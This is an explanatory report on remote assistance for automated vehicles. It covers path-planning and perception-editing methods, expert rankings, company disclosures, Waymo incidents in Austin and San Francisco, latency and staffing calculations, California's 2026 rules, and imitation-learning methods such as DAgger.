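In early versions, the software favoured smooth paths that stayed within the lane markings, but it had no information about the car's destination. Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, added the destination and a way to handle exceptions to the usual rules. Many stuck cars have enough room to get past an obstruction but would have to leave the operational design domain to do it. Their software temporarily treats some forbidden options as available. In order of preference, these are bus lanes, parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and crossing a solid line. It then scores each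 piece of a route:

cost = w₁ × d + w₂ / p

Here d is the distance, p is how acceptable that piece of road is, and the weights w₁ and w₂ balance the two. Suppose w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 50. A 40-metre detour along a bus lane with p = 5 scores 40 + 50/5 = 50, and a 30-metre detour along a pavement with p = 1 scores 30 + 50/1 = 80. The software chooses the route with the lower score, so it takes the bus lane even though it is longer.

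The software usually sends the person up to three routes, highlights the top-ranked one, and lists each exception. The person takes responsibility for the legality of the exception, and the ADS remains responsible for safety. The ADS can reject an invalid answer and request another, or bring the car to a minimal risk condition at any point.

The list of exceptions matters because a person who reads it could notice when the best-ranked route breaks the most rules. As published, the formula for p adds the values of all the exceptions on a piece of road. Taken literally, it gives a p of 6 to a piece that requires two exceptions, with values of 5 and 1. That piece then ranks slightly ahead of one of the same length that requires only the exception with a value of 5.

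In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) judged that a remote person could in principle solve about 79% of disengagements, meaning occasions when the ADS stopped driving. They used an analysis of reports that companies filed with California between December 2020 and November 2021, which covered 2,629 disengagements. The 79% includes failures in object detection (708 cases), path planning (669), localisation, trajectory planning and lane detection. It excludes general software failures and faults in actuators (the parts that physically steer and brake). The figure is a judgement about broad categories, since the reports contain too little detail to reconstruct most of the individual cases.

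### A plastic bag in the road

In *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, Feiler and Diermeyer (2021) developed perception modification for cars that stop when they shouldn't, for instance because the software is uncertain about an object. With a plastic bag, for example, the sensors correctly detect the bag, but the software gives it too much importance.

Suppose a bag is lying in the middle of a one-way street with parked cars on both sides. The software can't identify it, so it treats it as an obstacle and stops the car. It stores the street as a grid map, in which each square is either free or occupied. Say the squares are 20 cm wide and the bag fills three by three, or 60 cm across. The clear lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car needs 2.6 metres, including a safety margin. The bag leaves only 1.45 metres on either side, so the planner finds no path.

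The car sends its grid map and list of objects to a remote worker, whose screen displays them in 3D with the camera video laid on top. Where the software has registered an obstacle, the worker sees a thin bag fluttering in the wind. The worker clicks around it to draw a polygon, marks the region as free space and confirms. The ADS then updates every square c in its map:

new value of c = the worker's label, if c is inside the polygon

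new value of c = the old value, if c is outside it

The nine occupied squares become free. The planner now has the full 3.5 metres and finds a path, and the car drives on. The worker has not told the car where to go or how fast.

If the object turned out to be a sack of cement, the worker would mark the region as an obstacle. That would settle the doubt, but the car would still be stuck and would need another route or a different kind of help. The worker has to judge whether the car can safely drive over the object, which is harder than naming it because a camera may not show whether a bag is empty.

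The outline's precision also matters, because a careless one two metres across would clear 100 squares instead of nine, and anything small in the other 91 would disappear from the map along with the bag. This is one way the ADS could end up ignoring something it had already detected, which is the problem Shi and colleagues raised.

The bag may also move. If it drifts at half a metre per second and the worker takes eight seconds to answer, it will be four metres from the cleared patch. The car would then have permission to drive over empty road, but the bag would still block its way. Engineers could attach the label to the object instead of the ground, but then the software has to keep track of the object, which the Cruise car failed to do with a pedestrian. Brecht and colleagues list how long a modification should last among the problems that still need work.

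Brecht and colleagues mention that the remote person could edit more than obstacles, including the map, the drivable area or the predicted movement of an object. *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (Kerbl and Diermeyer, 2026) presents an extension of perception modification and a proof of concept. These methods all require software that represents objects and free space explicitly. Brecht and colleagues assume such software and warn that systems trained end to end may need other methods.

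### How eight experts ranked the methods

Researchers had rarely tested these methods against one another when Brecht and colleagues reviewed the literature, and every comparison they found was between direct control and one other method. In those studies, shared control reduced collisions, and perception modification put less mental load on operators. In one simulation, trajectory guidance worked better under delay than direct control but took longer.

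Brecht and colleagues compared all six methods in a workshop in Munich with eight experts from universities and companies. The experts watched simulated videos of five scenes. Each video showed a car getting stuck, then the route it should have taken. The experts had 20 minutes per scene to score the methods from one to five on five measures, and they also ranked the methods. The table gives the rankings, with 1 as the best.

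| Scene | Direct control | Shared control | Trajectory guidance | Waypoint guidance | Interactive path planning | Perception modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom obstacle in bad weather | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unmapped roadworks | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Badly parked vehicle at a junction | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lane blocked beside a solid line | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
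| Left turn through busy traffic | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Perception modification ranked first or tied for first in three scenes and last in the other two. It worked well when a single perception error was stopping the car. In the left turn, the software correctly detected what was there but would not drive into a gap, and half the experts said that editing its perception could not solve the problem. Shared control had nearly the opposite pattern, ranking first in the left turn, where a person has to judge gaps as they open and close, and last with the phantom obstacle.

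Averaged over the scenes, perception modification also ranked first for speed, low mental demand and robustness to network problems, but last for controllability, partly because the person cannot easily change a decision after sending it. Direct control ranked first for controllability and last on the other four measures. Interactive path planning carried the least risk from mistaken human input, probably because a person who picks the wrong path still gets one the software considered drivable.

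At the end of the workshop, the experts ranked shared control first overall, with interactive path planning and perception modification tied for second and trajectory guidance last. This is a little surprising, because remote assistance had done better in three of the five scenes and on four of the five measures. The experts explained that shared control works for the widest range of problems. Brecht and colleagues recommend building all three top methods and using shared control when the other two cannot help.

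The rankings are informed opinion, not measurements of performance, because the organisers explained the methods with diagrams and none of the experts used them. The rankings also depend on the experts' assumption that direct control and trajectory guidance came without collision avoidance, which helps to explain why shared control usually ranked above both. Brecht and colleagues had chosen scenes that they thought every method could solve, but the experts' verdict on the left turn shows how much people can disagree about what a method does before anyone has built it.

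### What the companies allow

Most companies have not followed the advice to include a form of remote driving. Aurora and the other six companies described these powers to Markey:

| Company | What remote staff can send | Whether staff can move the vehicle directly |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers, lane choices and proposed paths | Only through a 2 mph prompt for a stopped car |
| Tesla | Advice, new paths or destinations, short nudges forwards or backwards, door locks and system reboots | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
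| Zoox | Assessments of the scene and suggested paths | No |
| Motional | Approval of a plan, or another path | No |
| May Mobility | Suggestions, and approval of choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Aurora | Information and advice | No |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | No |

In the survey's terms, Waymo combines questions with something close to waypoint guidance. Motional and May Mobility are closer to interactive path planning, since their vehicles propose a plan for the worker to approve. Majstorović and colleagues describe a video from San Francisco in which Zoox demonstrated both waypoint guidance and perception modification. Zoox calls its staff "TeleGuidance tacticians". It says that its ADS decides whether and how to use their input, and would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is on the road.

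Waymo's 2 mph prompt is for a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road and needs to move fully onto the shoulder. A specially trained worker in the United States could prompt it to move forward a short distance at fixed steering angles. In February 2026, Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training. The company does not consider this remote driving, but the tool is hard to classify because a person seems to choose when the car moves and in which direction, even if the software carries out the movement.

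Tesla is more open about letting remote operators drive the car. It told Markey that operators may take direct control of a robotaxi in rare cases, after trying every other option, so that a badly placed car need not wait for somebody to come and move it. In one part of its letter, Tesla says the car must be travelling at 2 mph or less before an operator takes control, but in another it says the car must be stationary. The software also checks the connection and the vehicle's health before accepting any commands, and caps the speed at 10 mph.

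These limits reduce the risk, but a car moving at 10 mph can still seriously injure a pedestrian. It has 25 times the kinetic energy it would have at 2 mph. The signal delay also matters much more when a person is steering. But a car stuck across a busy lane is dangerous too, and an operator who can move it within a minute may prevent a crash.

The companies that rule out remote driving lose some ability to rescue a car, but they need less from the connection. Aurora also argues that an intruder could not use remote steering or braking on its trucks because they have no such function. The lack of remote driving probably matters in scenes like the busy left turn, where a car may have to wait or take another route because a suggested path cannot specify which gap in traffic to take.

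What cars need help with can also change as the software improves. Motional says about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These are shares of all interactions, so the total number could have risen or fallen.

### Whether advice can amount to control

Waymo defends itself in *Advice, not control* by saying that its remote staff do not monitor cars continuously and that the ADS can reject their advice. It also says it does not rely on them to avoid collisions. In 2025 Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote programme, and the auditors confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice that separates remote assistance from remote driving.

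The audit is some evidence that Waymo's staff do what the company says they do. But it can't show whether the best practice they were audited against defines remote assistance well. That best practice came from an industry consortium, where Aurora says it led the effort to define remote assistance as distinct from remote control.

Koopman disputes the definition. In February 2026, a Waymo executive told a Senate hearing that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving task. Koopman replied that a vehicle can be in charge of the task without performing all of it. In his view, a remote worker who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, and he cites a reported Waymo mishap that involved such an answer. Waymo also described remote advice as "just one additional input". Koopman pointed out that an accelerator pedal is only one input among many in a modern car,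 yet nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving.

The pedal comparison is imperfect because a driver uses the pedal continuously and expects the car to respond, while Waymo's staff send occasional messages that the software may reject. Koopman acknowledges that the staff have no pedal. His narrower point still holds, because we can infer little about how much one input matters from the number of other inputs.

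A more useful test is whether the car would have behaved the same way if the person had given the opposite answer. If so, the person's advice did not decide the outcome. When Waymo's car waited for the cyclist, its own sensors determined when it was safe to go, and an impatient worker could not have changed that. In Austin, the car would presumably have waited if the worker had answered "Yes" instead of "No" to the question about the stopped school bus's signals. The worker's answer therefore seems to have decided whether the car broke the law, even though the worker never touched the brakes.

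The two cases differ in what the ADS could check. It can compare a proposed path with what its sensors detect, such as a cyclist in the way. But it may request help with whether signals are active, or which lane a row of cones is meant to close, because its own evidence is weak. It would then have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, so its ability to refuse advice might not protect people.

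*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, makes a similar criticism. All seven companies had assured the senator's staff that the ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. The case shows that the assurance is too broad, at least for Waymo, though a single case cannot show how often such checks fail.

Waymo can fairly claim that its staff do not drive its cars in the ordinary sense, but Koopman is right that this doesn't settle who determines whether a particular manoeuvre is safe. He says what matters is whether the car and its remote helper are acceptably safe together. Waymo could pass this test. If its workers are right more often than the software would be alone, their advice makes the cars safer even though some of it is wrong.

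Outsiders would need figures to judge that. Markey asked each company how often its vehicles use remote assistance and how often a person's input changes the vehicle's plan. None disclosed how often staff intervene. Waymo called the data a trade secret, while May Mobility argued that figures from different companies aren't comparable and could mislead. May Mobility has a point, since Waymo says most of its requests end before anyone answers, and another company might not count those. Regulators could solve that problem by defining what counts. The most informative number would be how many times a person's answer changed what the car did.

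## Why remote help can be late, wrong or unavailable

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The bus was facing the other way and picking up students in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by on the Waymo's right. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

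The ADS correctly stopped, flagged its uncertainty and sent the right question to the remote agent, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not explained the agent's error. Traffic passing the bus may have made its signals look inactive, but this is a guess.

Senator Markey's office also raised the possibilities that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither fits the known facts very well. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who hold only foreign licences work abroad. The bus had been standing with its signals on while several cars passed, so the picture would have had to be many seconds old to mislead the agent.

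The NTSB has since widened its investigation to include an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. It was already investigating one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. In early September 2026 the NTSB still called its account of the 12 January incident preliminary and had not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it will probably not appear before 2027. NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether Waymo's school bus recall had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

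### What a car can check an answer against

A car that requests help because its own evidence is weak has little to check the answer against, so it may not catch this kind of mistake, even though companies say the ADS will reject unsafe advice. Aurora says its trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so, and May Mobility says its software must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it.

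Some invented numbers show how little protection this may leave. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 60%, and remote staff answer such questions correctly 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds that the signals are active after a "No":

odds after = odds before × (chance of "No" if active / chance of "No" if inactive)

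odds after = (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.03

The probability of "active" falls from 60% to about 3%, so software that chooses the likelier state would drive on. It would still favour "active" after a "No" only if its initial estimate were above 98%, and the car would then have little reason to ask. Waymo's cars do sometimes ask when they could confidently proceed, so a few answers may be less likely to overturn the car's initial estimate than in this example.

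If driving past active signals is 99 times as harmful as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the probability that the signals are active is above 1%. A single "No" leaves that probability at 3%, so the car should keep waiting. It could then ask a second worker. If the two make mistakes independently, both will wrongly say "No" for one in 2,500 buses with active signals, compared with one in 50 for a single worker. The improvement would probably be smaller, because both would be looking at the same camera images, and glare that fooled one could fool the other. Each double-check would also take twice as much staff time.

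Waiting would have done little harm in Austin, because a school bus eventually folds in its stop arms and leaves, and the car would then no longer have needed an answer. Waymo says most of its requests resolve themselves before anyone answers, so a slower reply on East Oltorf Street might have been safer. The NTSB has not published how Waymo's software weighed the "No" against its own sensor data, so it is unclear whether a check failed or the software had no check for that kind of answer.

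Working conditions presumably also affect how often staff make mistakes. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks away from the desk, and the company restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation in their workspace. May Mobility asks its staff before every shift whether they are sober and well rested. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how often staff make mistakes. Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice and did not say whether any such event had occurred.

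### How far a car travels before the answer arrives

An answer can also be correct but late. Markey asked the companies about latency, and his office's report gives these one-way figures:

| Company | Typical latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
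| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance, so each company has in effect chosen its own.

At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car travels about 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds, compared with 3.9 metres at 35 mph. A remote assistant's largest delay is usually the time it takes to look at the scene and answer:

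distance = speed × (delay to the worker + worker's time + delay back to the car)

A car moving at 35 mph covers about 78 metres in the five seconds a quick remote worker takes to answer. Network delay increases that to about 86 metres for a worker in the Philippines, at 250 milliseconds in each direction, and to about 83 metres for one in Arizona, at 150 milliseconds. Moving the worker to Arizona would therefore save roughly 3 metres.

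Markey's office correctly points out in its report that dangerous situations can arise within tenths of a second, but this argument is weakened by the fact that no remote worker, wherever they are, could understand and answer a question that fast. The report's argument about worst cases is stronger. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of all messages take longer, and May Mobility's worst case is at least three and a half times its typical figure.

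Delay matters even when the car is stopped, because the people and vehicles around it keep moving. If a worker abroad takes five seconds to answer a question, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 8 metres between the car sending the question and receiving the reply, enough to cross two lanes. A path that was clear when the worker drew it may be blocked when the car receives it, which is when the ADS's power to reject advice is most useful. May Mobility also says it has controls to stop expired input from taking effect.

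Remote help works much better once the urgent part of an incident is over. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. These tasks required judgement but not split-second timing. If the car had waited five seconds for an answer before the impact, it would have travelled about 38 metres at that speed.

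### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

The latency figures apply only when an agent is free to read the message. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any given time for Waymo's 3,000 cars. Sharing staff this way is efficient if few cars need help at once. Outsiders can't calculate how many do, because none of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Asked about the number of sessions, Aurora said only that the frequency "varies" and that its procedures were adequate.

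If every request took two minutes, 70 agents could handle at most 2,100 an hour. Waymo's cars together drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour, so the agents would have no spare time if the cars asked for help about once every 11 miles. The true limit could be higher, because real requests may be much shorter than two minutes, or lower, because some of the 70 people belong to the Event Response Team, which handles crashes and emergency services.

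Below the ceiling, a shared pool keeps waits short because, with so many agents, one is nearly always about to finish. If 28 requests averaging two minutes each arrived in an average minute, the agents would be busy 80% of the time. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, predicts that only about one request in 20 would have to wait. The average delay over all requests would be less than half a second.

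The formula is also valid only if requests are independent, which they are not during a blackout or a storm. If 1,000 cars asked for help at the same moment and each request took two minutes, the 70 agents would need about 29 minutes to handle them all, and the average car would wait about 13 minutes for an agent. If new requests then kept arriving at 40 a minute, the backlog would grow by 300 every hour, because the agents could finish only 35 a minute.

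Doubling the staff would cut the 29 minutes to about 14, and so would halving the time each request takes or the number of cars that request help. Extra staff would have little to do on an ordinary evening, so a company has a reason to prefer the other two options. For example, it could improve the software so that fewer cars request help, or let one worker answer for every car at the same junction. Sharing answers this way would save time, but a wrong answer would reach many cars at once.

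A queue of driverless cars may also lead to more requests for help. A car waiting at a junction blocks the one behind it, which may then send a request of its own. The simple calculation leaves out these extra requests, as well as the phone calls from police, dispatchers and worried passengers that somebody has to answer.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco. During the blackout, Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing in June. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally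 to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

The outage was similar in scale to the hypothetical surge. If each request took two minutes, 70 agents would need about 46 minutes to handle all 1,593, assuming they handled no requests from other cities. In total, the vehicles were stopped for at least 53 hours.

However, some of the stopped cars may not have asked for help. Waymo's cars may ask remote staff for confirmation at a dark signal, so many were probably waiting for an answer, but others may have been stuck in traffic that had lost its signals, as human drivers were. The Assembly's paper does not separate the two groups or show how the stops were spread over the day. The 53-minute call is stronger evidence of a staffing problem, because somebody with an urgent need could not reach a person who could act on it, although different staff may handle calls from dispatchers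 and requests from cars.

The cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depots, and Waymo has since updated the software to handle dark signals better. That should reduce requests in the next blackout, but it would not necessarily help in a different event that leaves many cars needing help at once. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 case in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also mentions that Waymo's cars disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks.

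### When stopping creates the danger

Companies say that if nobody answers a request for remote help, the car can always fall back on a minimal risk condition. California's definition mentions the risk of a crash but not the other harms a stopped car can cause. Neglect of these other harms is Tandon and colleagues' main criticism of current designs. They argue that the minimal risk condition relies on the surroundings adapting to a stationary vehicle.

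Early one Sunday morning in 2026, a Waymo was picking up a passenger near the scene of a shooting in Austin that had killed three people and put 14 in hospital. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video in which the car has stopped sideways across the road in the middle of a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it trying to get through. Bystanders shouted at the car to go.

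A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video. He followed Waymo's guide for emergency services and scanned a QR code on the side of the car to contact the company's specialists. About 30 seconds later he got into the driver's seat. With Waymo's help, he needed nearly another minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage.

Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance crew looked for another route, and the police say the delay had no serious consequences. An emergency services spokesperson said their crews are trained to deal with unresponsive driverless vehicles. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called blocking an ambulance during a mass-casualty response "an unacceptable operational failure".

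Both reactions are reasonable. The procedure worked, and three minutes is quick for getting a stranger into a locked car and teaching him to drive it away. But it took a police officer away from a mass shooting, and it depended on the car having a steering wheel. The officer might also have arrived five minutes later. Waymo's remote staff talked to him, which was probably the most they could do quickly. The company has a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep forward, but it is meant for clearing a high-speed lane and would not have worked well for a car wedged across a crowded street.

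The harm a stopped car does depends heavily on where it is and how long it stays there. A car may bother nobody by waiting at the kerb for ten minutes, but it does harm within seconds if it blocks an ambulance. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority told state regulators that unplanned stops in traffic lanes had lasted from minutes to hours. The reported stops were concentrated on downtown streets, transit routes and the streets with the most serious crashes. The authority thought the real number of stops was much higher, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice.

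A car that cannot identify what is around it may do more harm by moving than by staying put, so companies cannot solve this problem by having their cars always pull over first. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 was moving to a better place to stop. Markey's office points to a related weakness in the companies' plans, which rely on a car that loses contact with remote staff to get off the road by itself, even though it may have requested help because it could not determine where to go.

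Tandon and colleagues would prefer cars to take instructions from people at the scene, by recognising police uniforms, hand signals and spoken commands. In Austin, this might have saved most of the three minutes. But a car that obeys people on the street needs a way to tell an officer from an impostor. In 2023 activists disabled robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and people might also abuse spoken commands. The QR code was slow partly because the officer had to go through a Waymo employee, but that employee could ask who was calling.

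### What California requires of remote staff

California's April 2026 rules address several of these failures. From 1 July 2026, every company must have a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever its driverless vehicles are on public roads. According to the California State Assembly, staff must answer within 30 seconds and have what the rules call "situational awareness" of the vehicle. The same time limit applies to the voice link that responders use beside the car.

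The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) describes a second power, emergency geofencing. A local emergency official can draw a temporary boundary around an incident, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area or stay out. After companies objected to an earlier draft, the DMV changed its definition to make explicit that the deadline applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure.

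If these rules had applied in Austin, they would have helped only a little. The officer reached Waymo within about half a minute anyway. A geofence might have kept other robotaxis away, but two minutes was most of the episode, and an instruction to leave does not help when a car is already stuck. The requirement that companies give responders access to a manual override, where the vehicle has one, is closer to what cleared the road.

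The rules also set standards for the remote staff themselves:

| | Remote assistants | Remote drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A valid driving licence | A licence for the type of vehicle, held for three years, with no negligent-operator points |
| What they must be able to do | Immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop, and follow emergency responders' instructions | The same |
| What the company must tell the DMV | Who the assistants are | The driving tasks it may assign, when remote driving may happen, and how it assigns people |
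| Limits on working hours | None listed | For heavy vehicles, 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period; none for other vehicles |

The California DMV says these standards apply to vehicles in commercial service as well as those under test. The working-hours limit seems to follow the old assumption that fatigue matters mainly for people who drive. A tired assistant can make a mistake about a school bus as easily as a tired driver can, but the limit would not cover Aurora's 12-hour shifts for its truck assistants.

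The California DMV requires companies to disclose latency but sets no fixed maximum. Under its adopted text, a company applying to run driverless vehicles must describe its average and maximum latency, explain how it tested that its operations can tolerate them, and state what triggers a request for remote help and how long responses take. Neither Aurora nor Tesla gave a US senator this much information. Disclosure also suits remote assistance better than a single limit in milliseconds would, because the danger of a delay depends on what the car does while it waits.

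None of the regular reports listed in the Assembly's paper would show how often cars ask for help. Companies must report hard braking during testing, certain system failures, miles travelled and vehicle immobilisations. An immobilisation report must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars failed together, all of which would be useful after a blackout. But a car counts as immobilised only if it is in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The paper gives the December outage as an example, yet it also says that Waymo's cars ultimately completed their trips. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes, then gets an answer and drives on would seem to fall outside the definition.

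Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, although the notice carries no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's paper. The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or hours instead of suspending its permit. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, CBS News reported. The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

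### The dispute over staff abroad

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants outside the United States. Markey, a Democrat, and Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, have objected, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

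Markey's office makes four main complaints about the overseas centres: their connection is slower, it passes through networks that may be more exposed to disruption, foreign law may govern their data and security, and their agents need only a local driving licence, so they may never have passed a test on American road rules. Waymo answers that network quality matters more than distance, that it checks every agent's driving record and criminal background, and that the Event Response Team, which deals with police and crashes, works only in the United States. That team is the only one that can move a stopped car.

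The latency complaint is the weakest of these, since the extra delay is only a fifth of a second in a round trip that includes several seconds of human thought. The security complaint is harder to assess from public information. An overseas centre adds another legal system and another place to protect, but an intruder at a desk in Michigan could do much the same damage.

The argument about licences is stronger. Remote staff often have to interpret local rules, such as which drivers must stop for a school bus on an undivided road, and someone who learned to drive under different rules could misjudge them. But a licence is only a rough guide to that knowledge, because a person licensed in Arizona may not know Texas law either. The worker who gave the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street was in Michigan, so basing the job in the United States, as Waymo's critics would presumably prefer, did not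 prevent that mistake. A company could test all its staff on the rules of each city they serve.

For now, California agrees with Waymo on this point. Its rules require a valid licence, and the DMV has confirmed to the Assembly that a foreign one counts. Federal lawmakers may decide differently. Markey's office has announced plans for a bill that would set federal standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and latency, and would require companies to report more about them. Comparing each centre's error rate on the same questions would do more to settle the argument than knowing where the staff work. Waymo could measure those rates by sending a sample of past requests to both countries.

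## How corrections change the driving software

A remote worker's answer gets one car past one obstacle. If a car stops for a plastic bag and a worker marks the bag as free space, the next car to encounter a bag will also stop unless engineers have changed the software. Changing the software to keep the rest of the fleet from repeating the mistake takes longer than helping one car, and an error in the change reaches the whole fleet.

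### From one takeover to a new release

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), one of the fullest accounts of this process, describes retraining a driving model with logs from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The team includes researchers from Nanyang Technological University and the carmaker Changan. The cars need a supervising driver or safety tester who takes over when necessary.

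In one case, a sanitation worker moved into the car's path and the software didn't steer far enough away, so the person at the wheel took over. The car automatically saved a log of the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after the takeover, including the sensor data, the software's plans and the human's response.

Engineers then have to review such logs. In this set, 35.8% of takeovers involved navigation (such as a missed right turn), 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% obstacle avoidance, so many were probably not near misses. An automatic filter removed logs with missing sensor data or broken trajectories, leaving 11,162 takeovers with about four million usable frames.

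Relabelling replaces part of the log with what the software should have produced, such as the correct label for a misclassified object. Ren and colleagues instead relabelled the car's path, using a program rather than human annotators.

A single encounter with a sanitation worker provides too little data to learn from, so engineers may search the fleet's logs for similar scenes or generate variations. Ren and colleagues did neither for training, but they describe research systems that do. One of these, World Engine, builds dangerous interactions from fleet logs, with reported improvements in road tests.

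After retraining the model, Ren and colleagues tested it in a simulator that rebuilds real scenes and renders new camera and lidar data as the car moves through them. The last step is to release the updated software to the fleet, usually over the air. Ren and colleagues only propose this step, but Waymo's recall filings document it with software dates and vehicle counts. Public accounts of the whole process, from a remote worker's answer to a new release, are hard to find.

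### Why copying good drivers is not enough

In behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from people, engineers train a model to reproduce what a human driver did in each recorded situation. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from the edge. If the model drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it has little to copy, and its next error may be larger.

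Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a worst-case limit on this problem:

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T² × ε

Here T is the number of decisions in a row, and ε is the learner's error rate in the situations the expert encountered. At five decisions a second, 20 seconds of driving takes 100 decisions. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the learner could make up to 10 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

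Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the expert's actions in the situations that the learner reaches:

1. A person drives, and engineers train a first model on the recording.
2. The model drives, sometimes with the person's actions mixed in, and gets into situations the person never did.
3. The person supplies the right action for each of those situations.
4. Engineers add the new examples to all the old ones and train the next model on the whole set.
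5. They repeat the process from step 2, then keep the model that performs best in validation.

Step 4 can be written as:

D ← D ∪ {(s, a*(s))}

D is the dataset, s is a situation the learner reached, and a*(s) is the expert's action there.

Suppose the first 1,000 examples all show a car within 10 cm of the lane's centre, steering almost straight. A model trained on them drifts 60 cm to the right and keeps going straight. An expert labels 200 of these off-centre moments "steer left". The next model trains on all 1,200 examples, which cover both staying in the centre and returning to it.

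With enough rounds, the limit becomes the expert's cost plus u × T × ε plus a constant. Here ε is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert drives from then on. The improvement is large when mistakes are easy to undo, but some mistakes on a real road are hard to undo.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the model steered from a shrunken image of the screen while the kart moved at a fixed speed. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never after 15.

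### Letting the person choose when to intervene

In DAgger, a human expert must keep supplying steering commands while the car follows the model's commands, so the expert gets no proper feedback from the wheel. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the expert's labels worse and can be dangerous. In their human-gated version, the model drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then has full control until they hand it back, and only these recoveries go into the training data.

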